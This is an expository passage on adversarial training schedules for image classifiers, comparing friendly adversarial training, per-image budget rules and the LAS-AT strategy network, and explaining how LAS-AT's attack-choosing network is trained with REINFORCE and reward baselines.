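A still simpler signal is the predicted label. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that PGD often goes too far. Once an altered image has crossed the decision boundary, further steps carry it deep into the region of another class, where it mixes with that class's own images and the network struggles to fit both. Their method, friendly adversarial training (FAT), looks for an example that the network gets wrong, but only just:

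$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x'),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L\big(f_w(x'),y\big)-\min_{j}L\big(f_w(x'),j\big)\ge\rho.$$

The constraint requires the loss on some wrong label $j$ to be at least ρ lower than the loss on the correct label. Among the examples that meet it, FAT selects the one with the smallest loss on the correct label, whereas ordinary PGD-AT would select the one with the largest.

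FAT runs PGD and checks the prediction before each step. After the first misclassification, it allows τ more steps and then stops. If the network first misclassifies the image after three steps, τ = 0 gives a three-step example and τ = 2 gives a five-step one. If the network never misclassifies the image, PGD runs the full 10 steps. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, τ = 0 leaves it unchanged.

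Zhang and colleagues justify this with an upper bound on the rate of adversarial errors. The training loss must be at least 1 on any example the network gets wrong, so a barely misclassified example is enough to account for the error. Perturbing the example further only loosens the bound. This is a sound reason to think FAT counts errors correctly, but a tighter bound does not guarantee a more robust network after training.

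As the network improves, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the attack gets stronger without a preset schedule. The average number of steps rose throughout training and jumped when the learning rate fell at epochs 60 and 90. Larger values of τ steadily lowered clean accuracy, while robust accuracy levelled off beyond τ = 2. FAT also tolerated larger values of the training budget ε. With ResNet-18, PGD-AT more or less failed above ε = 15, while FAT with small τ did not, although accuracy under the CW attack fell for both at larger budgets.

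The table below compares the three methods on CIFAR-10, using wide networks and a test budget of about 8. All figures are percentages. Zhang and colleagues took the first three rows from the DART paper and trained the models for the last two themselves.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| Curriculum | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| DART | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |
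| FAT, training ε = 8 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| FAT, training ε = 16 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |

At the usual training budget, FAT gained two points of clean accuracy and essentially no robustness. It gained robustness only when Zhang and colleagues doubled that budget. But the PGD-AT row in the table dates from 2017, and better-tuned PGD-AT has since reached 56.10% against PGD-20 with a similar network, more than six points above anything in the table. These schedules may have been making up for poor training settings.

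FAT added much less to TRADES, which is a stronger baseline. With a training budget of 16, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points, raised PGD-20 accuracy by 0.5 points and left CW accuracy almost unchanged. Pang and colleagues also tested FAT's early stopping and found that it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about two points or more. FAT is best seen as a way to raise clean accuracy and shorten training somewhat by giving up a little robustness.

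### Keeping a separate budget for each image

DART and FAT change how many steps an image receives. Other rules change each image's budget and carry it over from one epoch to the next. The instance-adaptive method of Balaji and colleagues first runs PGD at a budget 1.9 larger than the image's current one. If the network withstands the attack, the larger budget becomes the candidate. Otherwise the method tries the current budget, and if PGD succeeds again, the candidate is 1.9 below the current budget. The new budget is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the candidate, so it changes by at most 0.19 per epoch. The average budget settled near 11, which takes at least 16 epochs to reach from 8. Choosing the budget requires one or two extra attacks per image in every epoch.

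Early in training, the network's guesses are close to random and PGD nearly always succeeds, so the budgets would shrink quickly. Balaji and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up in which every image has the same budget. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, leaving out the warm-up lowered accuracy against 1,000-step PGD by 3.1 points. With a wide network on CIFAR-100, it lowered that accuracy from 24.36% to 13.71% but raised clean accuracy from 68.80% to 75.48%.

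The method also mostly trades robustness at large test budgets for robustness at small ones. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues compared it with training at a fixed ε = 16, using attacks that aim for a randomly chosen wrong class. ResNet-50 accuracy rose from 50.89% to 61.52% at a test budget of 4, and from 49.11% to 54.63% at 8. At 16 it fell from 35.82% to 22.72%, so the method suits models expected to face small perturbations but not those that must withstand the full budget.

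Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), the method from Ding and colleagues that failed to beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack, tries to increase an image's distance from the decision boundary, called the margin. Balaji and colleagues say that MMA aims to increase robustness, whereas their own method aims for a better trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

*CAT* (customized adversarial training; Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) adapts the label as well as the budget. It is unrelated to the curriculum method with the same abbreviation. Every budget $\varepsilon_i$ starts at zero. Each time image $i$ comes up, PGD attacks it with a budget of $\varepsilon_i+\eta$. If the network withstands the attack, the image keeps the larger budget, up to a fixed cap. If not, the budget returns to $\varepsilon_i$. The same attack supplies the training example, so this rule adds almost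 no computation. Unlike the instance-adaptive rule, it never lowers $\varepsilon_i$, even if the network later gets worse on that image.

Cheng and colleagues argue that an image pushed close to the boundary should not keep a fully certain label. They replace the usual label vector $y_i$, which has a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, with

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u,$$

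where $u$ is a random set of class probabilities and the constant $c$ controls the amount of smoothing. If $c\,\varepsilon_i=0.2$, the right class keeps a target of 0.8 plus its random share of the remaining 0.2. They consider this essential, because adapting the budget alone did not work well in their tests.

On CIFAR-10 with a wide network at ε = 8, Cheng and colleagues claim 73% accuracy against PGD, 71% against CW and 93.48% on clean images, while the best earlier method had 58.6% against PGD. But they also observe that networks trained with smoothed labels tend to do better against PGD than against CW, which suggests that smoothing can weaken PGD's gradients. They add a margin term to the training loss to compensate, but this trains the network against the same loss that the CW test uses. The 14-point gain against PGD therefore needs confirmation from AutoAttack before anyone relies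 on it.

### Training normally first

The simplest schedule uses no attack for a while and then the full attack. Lesson 0 of the curriculum method already did this. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this schedule on its own, with 20 epochs of ordinary training followed by 80 epochs of adversarial training with 20-step PGD. The attack depends only on the epoch number, and a person chooses when to switch.

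They hypothesize that ordinary training gives the network useful features, which adversarial training can then make robust faster than it could build them from scratch. Robust accuracy did rise steeply in the first few epochs after the switch to adversarial training. The theoretical support is weaker, because it relies on a bound that grows as the training data shift from one round to the next, and moving abruptly from clean to attacked images adds such a shift. To get around this, they also hypothesize that ordinary training brings clean and attacked images closer together in the network's features.

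Replacing 20 of 100 adversarial epochs with attack-free ones cut total training time by about 17%, since an epoch of ResNet-50 took 19.25 seconds without attacks and 123.85 seconds with them. *Ignition Phase* reports three comparisons with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, in which clean accuracy rose by 2.8, 1.7 and 1.4 points and AutoAttack accuracy changed by −0.02, +0.45 and +0.87. The changes in AutoAttack accuracy are too small to mean much, and AutoAttack accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

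The baseline here is weak as well. PGD-AT reached about 36% against AutoAttack, compared with the 48.51% that Pang and colleagues got from a smaller network. One likely cause is the Adam optimiser, which lowered Pang and colleagues' result by more than four points. The time saving should carry over to a better baseline, but the small gain in clean accuracy might not.

*Ignition Phase* also retested curriculum training under the same conditions. Curriculum training had 2 points higher clean accuracy than PGD-AT and 1.1 points lower AutoAttack accuracy. This result and the rerun in the DART paper make it fairly clear that the curriculum itself did not cause the large gains of 2018.

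### How much do these rules leave to a person?

Zhang and colleagues argue that curriculum training and DART need domain knowledge because someone has to decide when the attack gets harder, whereas FAT does this automatically. The published CIFAR-10 settings, listed in the table, only partly support this distinction.

| Method | Signal | What changes | Chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | Validation accuracy stops rising | Steps and step size, for all images | Up to 7 steps; 10-epoch wait; equal mixing; 16 pixel levels |
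| DART | FOSC against a falling threshold | Steps, for each image | Threshold from 0.5 to 0 by epoch 100; up to 10 steps |
| FAT | Predicted label | Steps, for each image | τ = 0, then 1 from epoch 50 and 2 from epoch 90; up to 10 steps; ε of 8 or 16 |
| Instance-adaptive | Whether PGD succeeds | Budget, for each image | 5 or 10 warm-up epochs at ε = 8; increment 1.9; smoothing 0.1 |
| Customized | Whether PGD succeeds | Budget and label, for each image | Increment η; cap on the budget; label smoothing $c$ |
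| Normal training first | Epoch number | Attack off, then on, for all images | Switch after 20 of 100 epochs |

FAT also used a fixed schedule for its results on wide networks. Zhang and colleagues raised τ at epochs 50 and 90 with the standard loss, at 30, 50 and 70 with TRADES, and at 20, 40, 60 and 80 with MART, which gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong. They criticise the curriculum method for lacking a principled way to decide when to advance, although that method uses validation accuracy to decide.

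So every rule needs a person to set a few numbers, but some need more expert tuning than others. Some choices seem to have little effect on results. DART used the same starting threshold for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in *Ignition Phase* anything from 10 to 30 epochs of ordinary training gave nearly the same robust accuracy, at 40.1% to 40.4%. With 50 epochs it fell to 36.8%. Instance-adaptive training is much more sensitive to its warm-up: 10.7 points depended on it for the wide network on CIFAR-100. The method also needed new values for ImageNet, with 30 warm-up epochs, an increment of 4 and a minimum budget of 4.

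All the hand-written methods except the curriculum and the switch from normal training adapt to the individual image. DART and FAT set the stopping point separately for each image, and the budget rules record what each image has withstood. Each of these methods adjusts only one or two attack settings, so none sets the budget, the step size and the number of iterations together.

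## How does a strategy network choose the attack?

For each image, LAS-AT chooses the attack's budget, step size and number of iterations together. It keeps the training loop of PGD-AT and adds a strategy network, which takes the unaltered image and outputs a probability for each possible value of each attack parameter.

### From an image to an attack

Jia and colleagues use a ResNet-18 as the strategy network and give it three output layers, one for each attack parameter. Each layer uses a softmax to assign a probability to every option. The options are budgets (ε) from 3 to 15, step sizes (α) from 1 to 6, and iteration counts ($I$) from 3 to 15. A random draw from each softmax sets the attack strategy, which PGD then uses against the current target network. An image might get ε = 11, α = 2 and $I$ = 7 in one epoch, and ε = 6, α = 3 and $I$ = 12 in the next.

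If every whole number is an option, there are 13 × 6 × 13 = 1,014 strategies, but the network outputs only 13 + 6 + 13 = 32 probabilities. This works because the three draws are independent once the image is fixed:

$$p(a\mid x;\theta)=p(\varepsilon\mid x;\theta)\,p(\alpha\mid x;\theta)\,p(I\mid x;\theta).$$

The drawback of drawing each setting independently is that the network can't coordinate them. Suppose an image calls for either 3 steps of size 5 or 15 steps of size 1. A network that gives each of these step sizes and iteration counts a probability of one half will also draw 3 steps of size 1 and 15 steps of size 5, each a quarter of the time.

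The strategy network takes only the image as input, not the label or the target network's prediction. DART, FAT and the budget rules, by contrast, all measure the target network's current response to the image. The strategy network's choices can follow the target network's progress only when its own weights θ change. Using only the image avoids the extra attacks that instance-adaptive training needs to choose a budget, but the choices may lag behind a target network that is changing quickly. When the target network is a ResNet-18, the strategy network has roughly as many weights, but it is needed only during training.

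In 115 of the 1,014 strategies, the step size $\alpha$ times the number of iterations $I$ is less than the budget. The effect of these strategies depends on where the attack starts. Jia and colleagues describe the generator only as PGD, which can start from the original image or from a random point. If it starts from the original image, no pixel can move by more than $\alpha I$, so the budget has no effect. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $I = 3$, all 13 budgets produce the same adversarial example. Each of the 115 strategies then duplicates one with a smaller budget, leaving at most 899 different attacks.

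With a random start, the budget always affects the attack because it sets the amount of initial noise, but a large budget does not guarantee a strong attack. At ε = 15, α = 1 and $I$ = 3, a pixel starts 7.5 levels from its original value on average, and PGD can then move it by at most 3. The adversarial example may use the whole budget, but most of the change is noise. A pixel can cross its whole range only if $\alpha I$ is at least 2ε, and 311 of the strategies do not meet this condition.

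People still choose the ranges, and Jia and colleagues chose different ones for different versions of the method. LAS-PGD-AT, LAS-TRADES and LAS-AWP add a strategy network to PGD-AT, TRADES and AWP respectively. The training commands published with the code list these options for CIFAR-10:

| Version | Budget | Step size | Iterations | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-PGD-AT | 3 to 15 | 1 to 5 | 3 to 14 | 780 |
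| LAS-TRADES | 5 to 9 | 2 to 4 | 7 to 14 | 120 |
| LAS-AWP | 7 to 15 | 2 to 5 | 8 to 16 | 324 |

The LAS-PGD-AT ranges are slightly narrower than those in the paper but contain the same 115 strategies whose attacks can't travel as far as their budget allows. The other two versions have no such strategies, since even their shortest attacks can travel further than their largest budget. LAS-TRADES also chooses a fourth setting, beta, from 5 to 9, which makes 600 combinations, although the paper's supplement mentions only three outputs for this version. Beta is presumably the weight on the TRADES term that penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and altered inputs.

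These ranges affect training before the strategy network has learned anything. Choosing the budget uniformly at random would give an average of 9 for LAS-PGD-AT, 7 for LAS-TRADES and 11 for LAS-AWP. Some of the difference between LAS-AWP and AWP could therefore come from the ranges alone.

### Maximising over strategies

Let $g(x,a,w)$ be the example that PGD produces from image $x$ with strategy $a$ against the target network's weights $w$. PGD-AT keeps $a$ fixed and minimises the average loss on these examples. Jia and colleagues start from a different objective:

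$$\min_w\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{a\sim p(a\mid x;\theta)}\,L\big(f_w(g(x,a,w)),y\big)\Big].$$

The objective now maximizes over the strategy network's weights θ instead of the perturbation δ used in the standard objective. PGD still searches for a perturbation, but it does so as part of computing $g$.

This changes the role of the budget. In the standard objective, ε belongs to the threat model and the attacker must respect it. Here ε is one of the things the attacker chooses. Every perturbation allowed at ε = 8 is also allowed at ε = 15, so the highest possible loss can only rise with the budget:

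$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 3}L\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8}L\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 15}L.$$

PGD finds only approximate maxima, but with enough steps they generally follow the same order. A strategy network that maximised this objective perfectly would choose budgets at or near 15 for almost every image, and LAS-AT would become PGD-AT with a very large budget. That would be a poor result, because such training greatly reduces clean accuracy.

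Jia and colleagues describe the objective as a game in which the attacks get harder as the target network becomes more robust. The budgets they recorded during training fit this description. All values appeared at first, then small ones became rarer, and a few large ones dominated by the end.

The drift towards large budgets could have happened even if the target network never improved. An untrained softmax usually spreads its probability fairly evenly, and a reward that increases with the budget would gradually move that probability towards large values. The drift is therefore weak evidence that the strategy network was responding to the target network's progress. It also seems to be incomplete, because the target network had a clean accuracy of 81.83% when Jia and colleagues trained the strategy network on the current loss alone, compared with 76.7% at a fixed budget of 15.

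### Looking one update ahead

To counter the pull towards large budgets, Jia and colleagues also judge a strategy by what the target network learns from it. The first part of the reward is still the current adversarial loss,

$$L_1=L\big(f_w(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big),\qquad x_{\text{adv}}=g(x,a,w).$$

The algorithm then makes a trial update to the target network, using the example that the strategy produced:

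$$\hat w=w-\lambda\nabla_w L_1,$$

where λ is the size of the trial step. It attacks the updated network with a fixed reference strategy $\hat a$, normally ε = 8, α = 2 and $I$ = 10, and also tests it on the unaltered image. These tests give the other two parts of the reward:

$$L_2=-L\big(f_{\hat w}(g(x,\hat a,\hat w)),y\big),\qquad L_3=-L\big(f_{\hat w}(x),y\big).$$

The minus signs mean that a lower loss after the update earns a higher reward. Judging a strategy by the network it would produce after one update is called one-step lookahead. The total reward is

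$$L_0=L_1+2L_2+4L_3.$$

Suppose the algorithm compares two strategies for the same image, with these made-up losses:

| Strategy | Current adversarial loss | Reference-attack loss after update | Clean loss after update | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 − 3.0 − 3.2 = −4.2 |
| Milder | 1.4 | 1.45 | 0.6 | 1.4 − 2.9 − 2.4 = −3.9 |

The strong strategy would win on current loss alone, but the milder one has the higher total reward. Most of its advantage comes from clean loss, where a difference of 0.2 accounts for 0.8 points of reward. If the clean losses differed by less than 0.125, the strong strategy would have the higher total reward.

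A single real update usually changes the losses by much less than this. For a small λ, a first-order approximation shows what the lookahead rewards. Let $v_a$ be the weight gradient of the loss on the strategy's example, $v_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient on the reference attack's example, and $v_{\text{clean}}$ the gradient on the unaltered image. Then

$$L_0\approx C+L_1+\lambda\,v_a^{\top}\big(2v_{\text{ref}}+4v_{\text{clean}}\big),$$

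where $C$ is the same for every strategy. The reference attack also changes slightly after the update, but if it finds a unique maximum, Danskin's theorem makes that effect zero to first order.

The lookahead therefore favours a strategy whose training gradient points the same way as the gradients on the two tests. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) had derived a similar product of gradients for weighting training images when some labels are wrong or some classes are rare. Their method uses a trial update to set the weights, and an image gets more weight if its gradient points the same way as the gradients of a separate validation set.

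In LAS-AT, the three terms favour different attacks. $L_1$ favours the largest budgets. Among gradients of equal length, $L_2$ is highest when the strategy's gradient is parallel to the reference gradient, which happens if the strategy copies the reference attack. $L_2$ also increases with gradient length, so it can still favour an attack stronger than the reference. By the same reasoning about direction, $L_3$ favours examples close to the clean image, and so small budgets.

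The influence of the lookahead depends on λ. Halving λ roughly halves the effect of $L_2$ and $L_3$ on the comparison between strategies and leaves $L_1$ unchanged. In LAS-PGD-AT, the target network's learning rate falls by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 105. If λ decreases with it, the comparison depends mainly on the current loss in the last ten epochs.

The exact values of the weights, 2 and 4, do not seem to matter much. Jia and colleagues tried all nine combinations of 2, 4 and 8 for the two weights, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 49.28% to 49.89%, and clean accuracy from 81.64% to 82.32%. The combination they adopted had the highest AutoAttack accuracy, but this may be due to chance, since the whole AutoAttack range is about the size of the sampling error.

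Changing the reference attack had even less effect. AutoAttack accuracy, this time with the wide network, stayed between 53.58% and 53.75% across PGD with 10, 20 and 50 iterations and a CW attack. Jia and colleagues take results like these as a sign that the method is not sensitive to its settings, but the same results would be expected if the lookahead had little influence on training.

### Two networks with two objectives

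Jia and colleagues combine everything into one formula:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{a\sim p(a\mid x;\theta)}\big[L_1+2L_2+4L_3\big]\Big].$$

Taken literally, this formula would train the target network to perform badly. $L_2$ and $L_3$ are negative losses, so a network that minimises them maximises its own losses after the trial update. In the example above, doubling all three losses of the strong strategy would change the total from −4.2 to −8.4, which is an improvement for the target network under the formula. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the target network could keep lowering the total indefinitely by becoming more confident in wrong answers.

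The actual algorithm avoids this. Jia and colleagues do not pass the gradient of $L_2$ back to $w$, and they train the target network on $L_1$ alone. The two networks therefore have separate objectives:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{target network:}\quad&\min_w\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p(a\mid x;\theta)}[L_1],\\ \text{strategy network:}\quad&\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p(a\mid x;\theta)}[L_1+2L_2+4L_3].\end{aligned}$$

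The strategy network and the target network compete over $L_1$, which the strategy network tries to raise and the target network tries to lower. On $L_2$ and $L_3$, the strategy network gets a higher reward when the target network improves, so its role is closer to that of a teacher. Jia and colleagues' description of the two networks as competitors is therefore only partly true.

The combined formula also takes the maximum inside the average over images, which would allow a different θ for each image, whereas the strategy network's objective takes it outside, so one set of weights has to serve all the images. If one image is best attacked at ε = 5 and another at ε = 12, the shared network has to learn to select a different ε for each. The two versions agree only if it can select the best attack for every image.

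The paper's convergence theorem is about the combined formula. The proof in the supplement updates $w$ with the gradient of $L_0$, but the algorithm uses the gradient of $L_1$. The proof also assumes that $L_0$ is strongly concave in θ, which is implausible for a ResNet-18. The bound includes the gap between the initial $L_0$ and its minimum over $w$, which is infinite if $L_0$ has no lower bound. The theorem therefore provides little evidence about whether LAS-AT converges.

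*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that the attacker and the defender should have different objectives even in standard adversarial training. The defender can safely minimise cross-entropy because it is an upper bound on classification error (up to a constant factor), so lowering it limits the errors. But an attacker that maximises cross-entropy may raise this bound without causing any error.

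They illustrate this with two sets of probabilities over ten classes. In the first, a perturbation leaves the right class at 0.11, one wrong class at 0.09 and the other eight at 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy is 2.2. In the second, another perturbation gives the right class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The prediction is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker maximising cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation and miss the adversarial example.

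Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the margin loss, with a separate search for each wrong class. They prove that a perturbation with the largest possible margin is an adversarial example whenever one exists within the budget. In their experiments, training this way gave about the same robustness as standard methods, without robust overfitting.

This supports giving the two sides different objectives, but not the particular ones LAS-AT uses. In LAS-AT, PGD still maximises cross-entropy, and all three reward terms use it too. A strategy can therefore earn a high $L_1$ without causing a misclassification. $L_2$ and $L_3$ address whether training on an example improves the network, which is a separate problem.

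### In what sense this is meta-learning

Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, define meta-learning as an outer algorithm that changes an inner learning algorithm so that the resulting model does better on an outer objective. In the notation used here, with θ controlling how the target network learns, this is

$$\min_\theta\;L^{\text{meta}}\big(w^*(\theta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(\theta)=\arg\min_w L^{\text{task}}(w,\theta).$$

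The lookahead part of LAS-AT fits this pattern. The task loss is $L_1$, and the outer objective is to minimise $-2L_2-4L_3$, where $L_2$ and $L_3$ are losses of the updated network. However, LAS-AT replaces the fully trained weights $w^*(\theta)$ with $\hat w$, the weights after one trial step.

Meta-learning reverses the order of the minimax view, so that training the target network is the inner problem and choosing how to attack is the outer one. The $L_1$ term in the reward does not fit the meta-learning view, because it rewards the strategy network for examples that the current target network handles badly. LAS-AT therefore mixes the two views in a single reward.

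Meta-learning often means learning from many tasks to do better on new ones, whereas LAS-AT works on a single task. Hospedales and colleagues allow a single task as a limiting case. They also count optimising training settings as meta-learning if it has an explicit outer objective and trains end to end. They exclude random search and Bayesian optimisation, which researchers rarely call meta-learning. LAS-AT has an explicit objective, but its gradient cannot pass through a choice such as the number of iterations, so it uses REINFORCE to estimate the gradient from sampled strategies. It is best described as learning the training settings for one task, which is meta-learning in a fairly loose sense.

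LAS-AT makes the trial update on an image and then computes $L_2$ and $L_3$ on that same image. A strategy can therefore receive a high reward by helping the target network memorise the image, even if the network does no better on other images. By contrast, Hospedales and colleagues split the training data even with a single task, so that the outer objective uses images the inner algorithm has not learned from. Ren and colleagues evaluate each trial update on a small validation set with reliable labels.

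Ren and colleagues needed separate data more, because some of their training labels were wrong and they could not tell which from the training loss. The CIFAR-10 labels are mostly reliable, but robust overfitting similarly makes a score on the training images a poor guide to robustness on new ones. A held-out set would be a natural fix, though it would leave less data for training.

Looking only one update ahead is a further limitation. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied algorithms that choose the learning rate by the loss after one or a few updates. They used a simple loss surface that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, with noisy gradients. A lower learning rate quickly reduces the loss because it damps the noise in the steep directions. But it also slows progress in the shallow directions, which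 hurts the loss only much later. The one-step rule therefore reduced the learning rate far too early. On real networks, even looking 100 steps ahead led to learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude.

Wu and colleagues did not study attack settings, so the size and direction of any such bias in LAS-AT are unknown. A similar bias is plausible because a mild attack may lower the clean loss immediately, while the benefits of a strong one may take many updates to appear. $L_1$ pushes towards stronger attacks and might partly correct for this. Jia and colleagues include $L_1$ in every version of the reward they report, so we can't tell from their experiments which attacks the strategy network would select if trained on the lookahead alone.

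## How is the strategy network trained alongside the model?

The strategy network has to learn from rewards alone, and each draw reveals the reward of only one strategy. The rewards also keep changing because they depend on the target network's current weights.

### Why ordinary gradients stop at the draw

Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along the chain of computations from a weight to the loss. In LAS-AT, the chain runs from the strategy network's weights θ to the probabilities, the drawn strategy, the adversarial example and finally the reward. Backpropagation fails at the draw because that step has no usable derivative. Suppose the strategy network gives 7 iterations a probability of 0.30, and the draw comes up 7. Raising that probability to 0.301 almost certainly leaves the draw at 7, so the reward doesn't change and its derivative is zero. Very occasionally, a tiny change switches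 the draw to another value and the reward jumps.

Even if the attack settings were not sampled, the loss would have no derivative with respect to the iteration count $I$, because PGD can run for 7 or 8 steps but not 7.01. Jia and colleagues cite this obstacle and a second one, the attack itself, which they treat as non-differentiable. Making the settings continuous and differentiable would be one solution, but LAS-AT keeps them discrete and differentiates a different quantity.

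Although the reward of a single draw jumps, the average reward over all possible draws is smooth in θ. For one image and fixed target weights, write $R(a)$ for the reward $L_0$ that strategy $a$ would earn. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_a p(a\mid x;\theta)\,R(a).$$

Here θ affects only the probabilities. If two options have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, moving the first option's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the expected reward from 1.00 to 1.01.

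### The REINFORCE gradient

Differentiating the sum gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\theta p(a\mid x;\theta).$$

Computing this directly would require the reward of every strategy, and each reward takes an attack, a trial update and a second attack. The derivative of $\log p$ is $\nabla p/p$, so $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$. Substituting this log-derivative identity gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_a p(a\mid x;\theta)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(a\mid x;\theta)=\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(a\mid x;\theta)\big].$$

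The gradient is now an average over strategies drawn from the network's own distribution, so a sample can estimate it. With one draw $a_n$ for each of $N$ images, the estimate is

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}R_n\,\nabla_\theta\log p(a_n\mid x_n;\theta).$$

This method is REINFORCE. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys it as the "score-function estimator", named after the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability. The survey contrasts it with pathwise estimators, which differentiate through the sampled outcome and so need a smooth path from the outcome to the reward. REINFORCE needs only the reward's value, so PGD can contain any operation.

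For a softmax with logits $z$, the derivative of the chosen option's log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial\log p_j}{\partial z_i}=\mathbf 1[i=j]-p_i,$$

where $j$ is the chosen option and the bracket equals 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two options with probability 0.5 each, and the sampled one earns a reward of 1.5. The gradient is 1.5 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.75 for its logit and 1.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.75 for the other. Ordinary backpropagation then carries these two numbers from the logits into the rest of the strategy network.

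Jia and colleagues set the strategy network's learning rate to 0.001, so a single draw changes its probabilities very little. For example, if the two logits were the parameters and both started at zero, one step at that rate (ignoring momentum) would move them to 0.00075 and −0.00075, raising the sampled option's probability from 0.5 to 0.500375.

Because LAS-AT draws the budget, step size and iteration count independently, $\log p(a)$ is the sum of three log-probabilities. Each output layer's update uses the same reward, multiplied by that layer's own score. If a strategy did well only because of its budget, its step size still gets the same credit. These errors average out over many draws, but they account for most of the noise in the method.

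### Baselines and noise

In the example, the sampled option became more likely because its reward was positive, whether or not the other option would have done better. A negative reward makes the sampled option less likely instead. Suppose the strong and milder strategies from the earlier comparison, with rewards of −4.2 and −3.9 respectively, each have a probability of 0.5. If the milder strategy is sampled, its logit gets a gradient of −3.9 × 0.5 = −1.95, so it becomes less likely even though it has the higher reward. If the strong strategy is sampled, the milder one's logit gets a gradient of −4.2 × (−0.5) = +2.10, so the milder one becomes more likely.

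These estimates average +0.075, which is the right direction, but a single estimate is typically 27 times larger. With 128 independent draws, the standard error is still 0.18, more than twice the average. Reducing it to the size of the average takes 729 draws.

Most of this noise comes from the part of the reward that both strategies share, and that part has no effect on the average. To see why, let $b$ be any quantity that does not depend on the sampled strategy. It may depend on the image, the label and the target weights. Then

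$$\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log p(a)\big]=b\sum_a p(a)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p(a)}{p(a)}=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a p(a)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

because probabilities always add up to one. A difficult image that lowers every strategy's reward by the same amount therefore doesn't bias the learning. The same argument covers the step size that got undeserved credit, since a reward that does not depend on the step size gives that output layer an expected gradient of zero.

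Because of this result, the algorithm can also subtract such a quantity, called a baseline, from every reward without changing the expected gradient. In the example, subtracting a baseline of −4.05 changes the rewards to +0.15 and −0.15. Both draws then give the milder strategy's logit a gradient of exactly +0.075, which removes the noise. With many options and varied images, a baseline removes only some of the noise.

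*Collective is different* (2025) gives the constant that minimises the total variance,

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb E\big[R\,\|S\|^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\|S\|^2\big]},\qquad S=\nabla_\theta\log p(a),$$

which is an average reward that gives more weight to draws with a large score. Both scores in the example have the same length, so $b^*$ is just the mean. A baseline can also be learned during training, which *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) recommends because score-function estimates tend to vary much more than pathwise ones. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, derived the best baseline that may differ from one situation to the next. They found that simply predicting the expected reward usually works about as well, although they could construct cases where it is arbitrarily worse.

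Jia and colleagues' published update rule has no baseline. This looks like a missed opportunity, because the post-update losses in the reward consist mostly of losses the network already had. The clean part of a baseline would be minus four times the clean loss before the trial update, which would take one forward pass to compute. Including the adversarial part would require another ten-step attack.

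### The training loop and its cost

For LAS-PGD-AT with Jia and colleagues' settings, training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 labelled images. For each one, compute the strategy network's three probability distributions and draw a budget, a step size and an iteration count.
2. Run PGD on each image with its own strategy, against the current target network.
3. Update the target weights $w$ to lower the average loss $L_1$ on the resulting examples. Leave θ alone.
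4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the target network has had $k$ = 40 updates. Then update the strategy network, as in steps 5 to 7.
5. Make a trial update to a copy of the target network, using examples from the sampled strategies.
6. Attack the copy with the reference strategy, measure its adversarial and clean losses, combine them with $L_1$ into the reward, and discard the copy.
7. Multiply each reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled strategy, average over the batch, and move θ in that direction.
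8. Return to step 1 and continue for 110 epochs, cutting the target network's learning rate at epochs 100 and 105.

The main paper says that the target network's parameters $w$ are updated once for every $k$ updates of the strategy network's parameters θ, but the supplement says that the strategy network is updated once for every $k$ updates of the target network. The training commands published with the code do not set $k$, but the timings leave little doubt that the supplement is right. Under the main paper's wording, 110 epochs with $k$ = 40 would either give the target network fewer than three epochs' worth of updates or take far longer than with $k$ = 1, whereas the measured time falls as $k$ grows.

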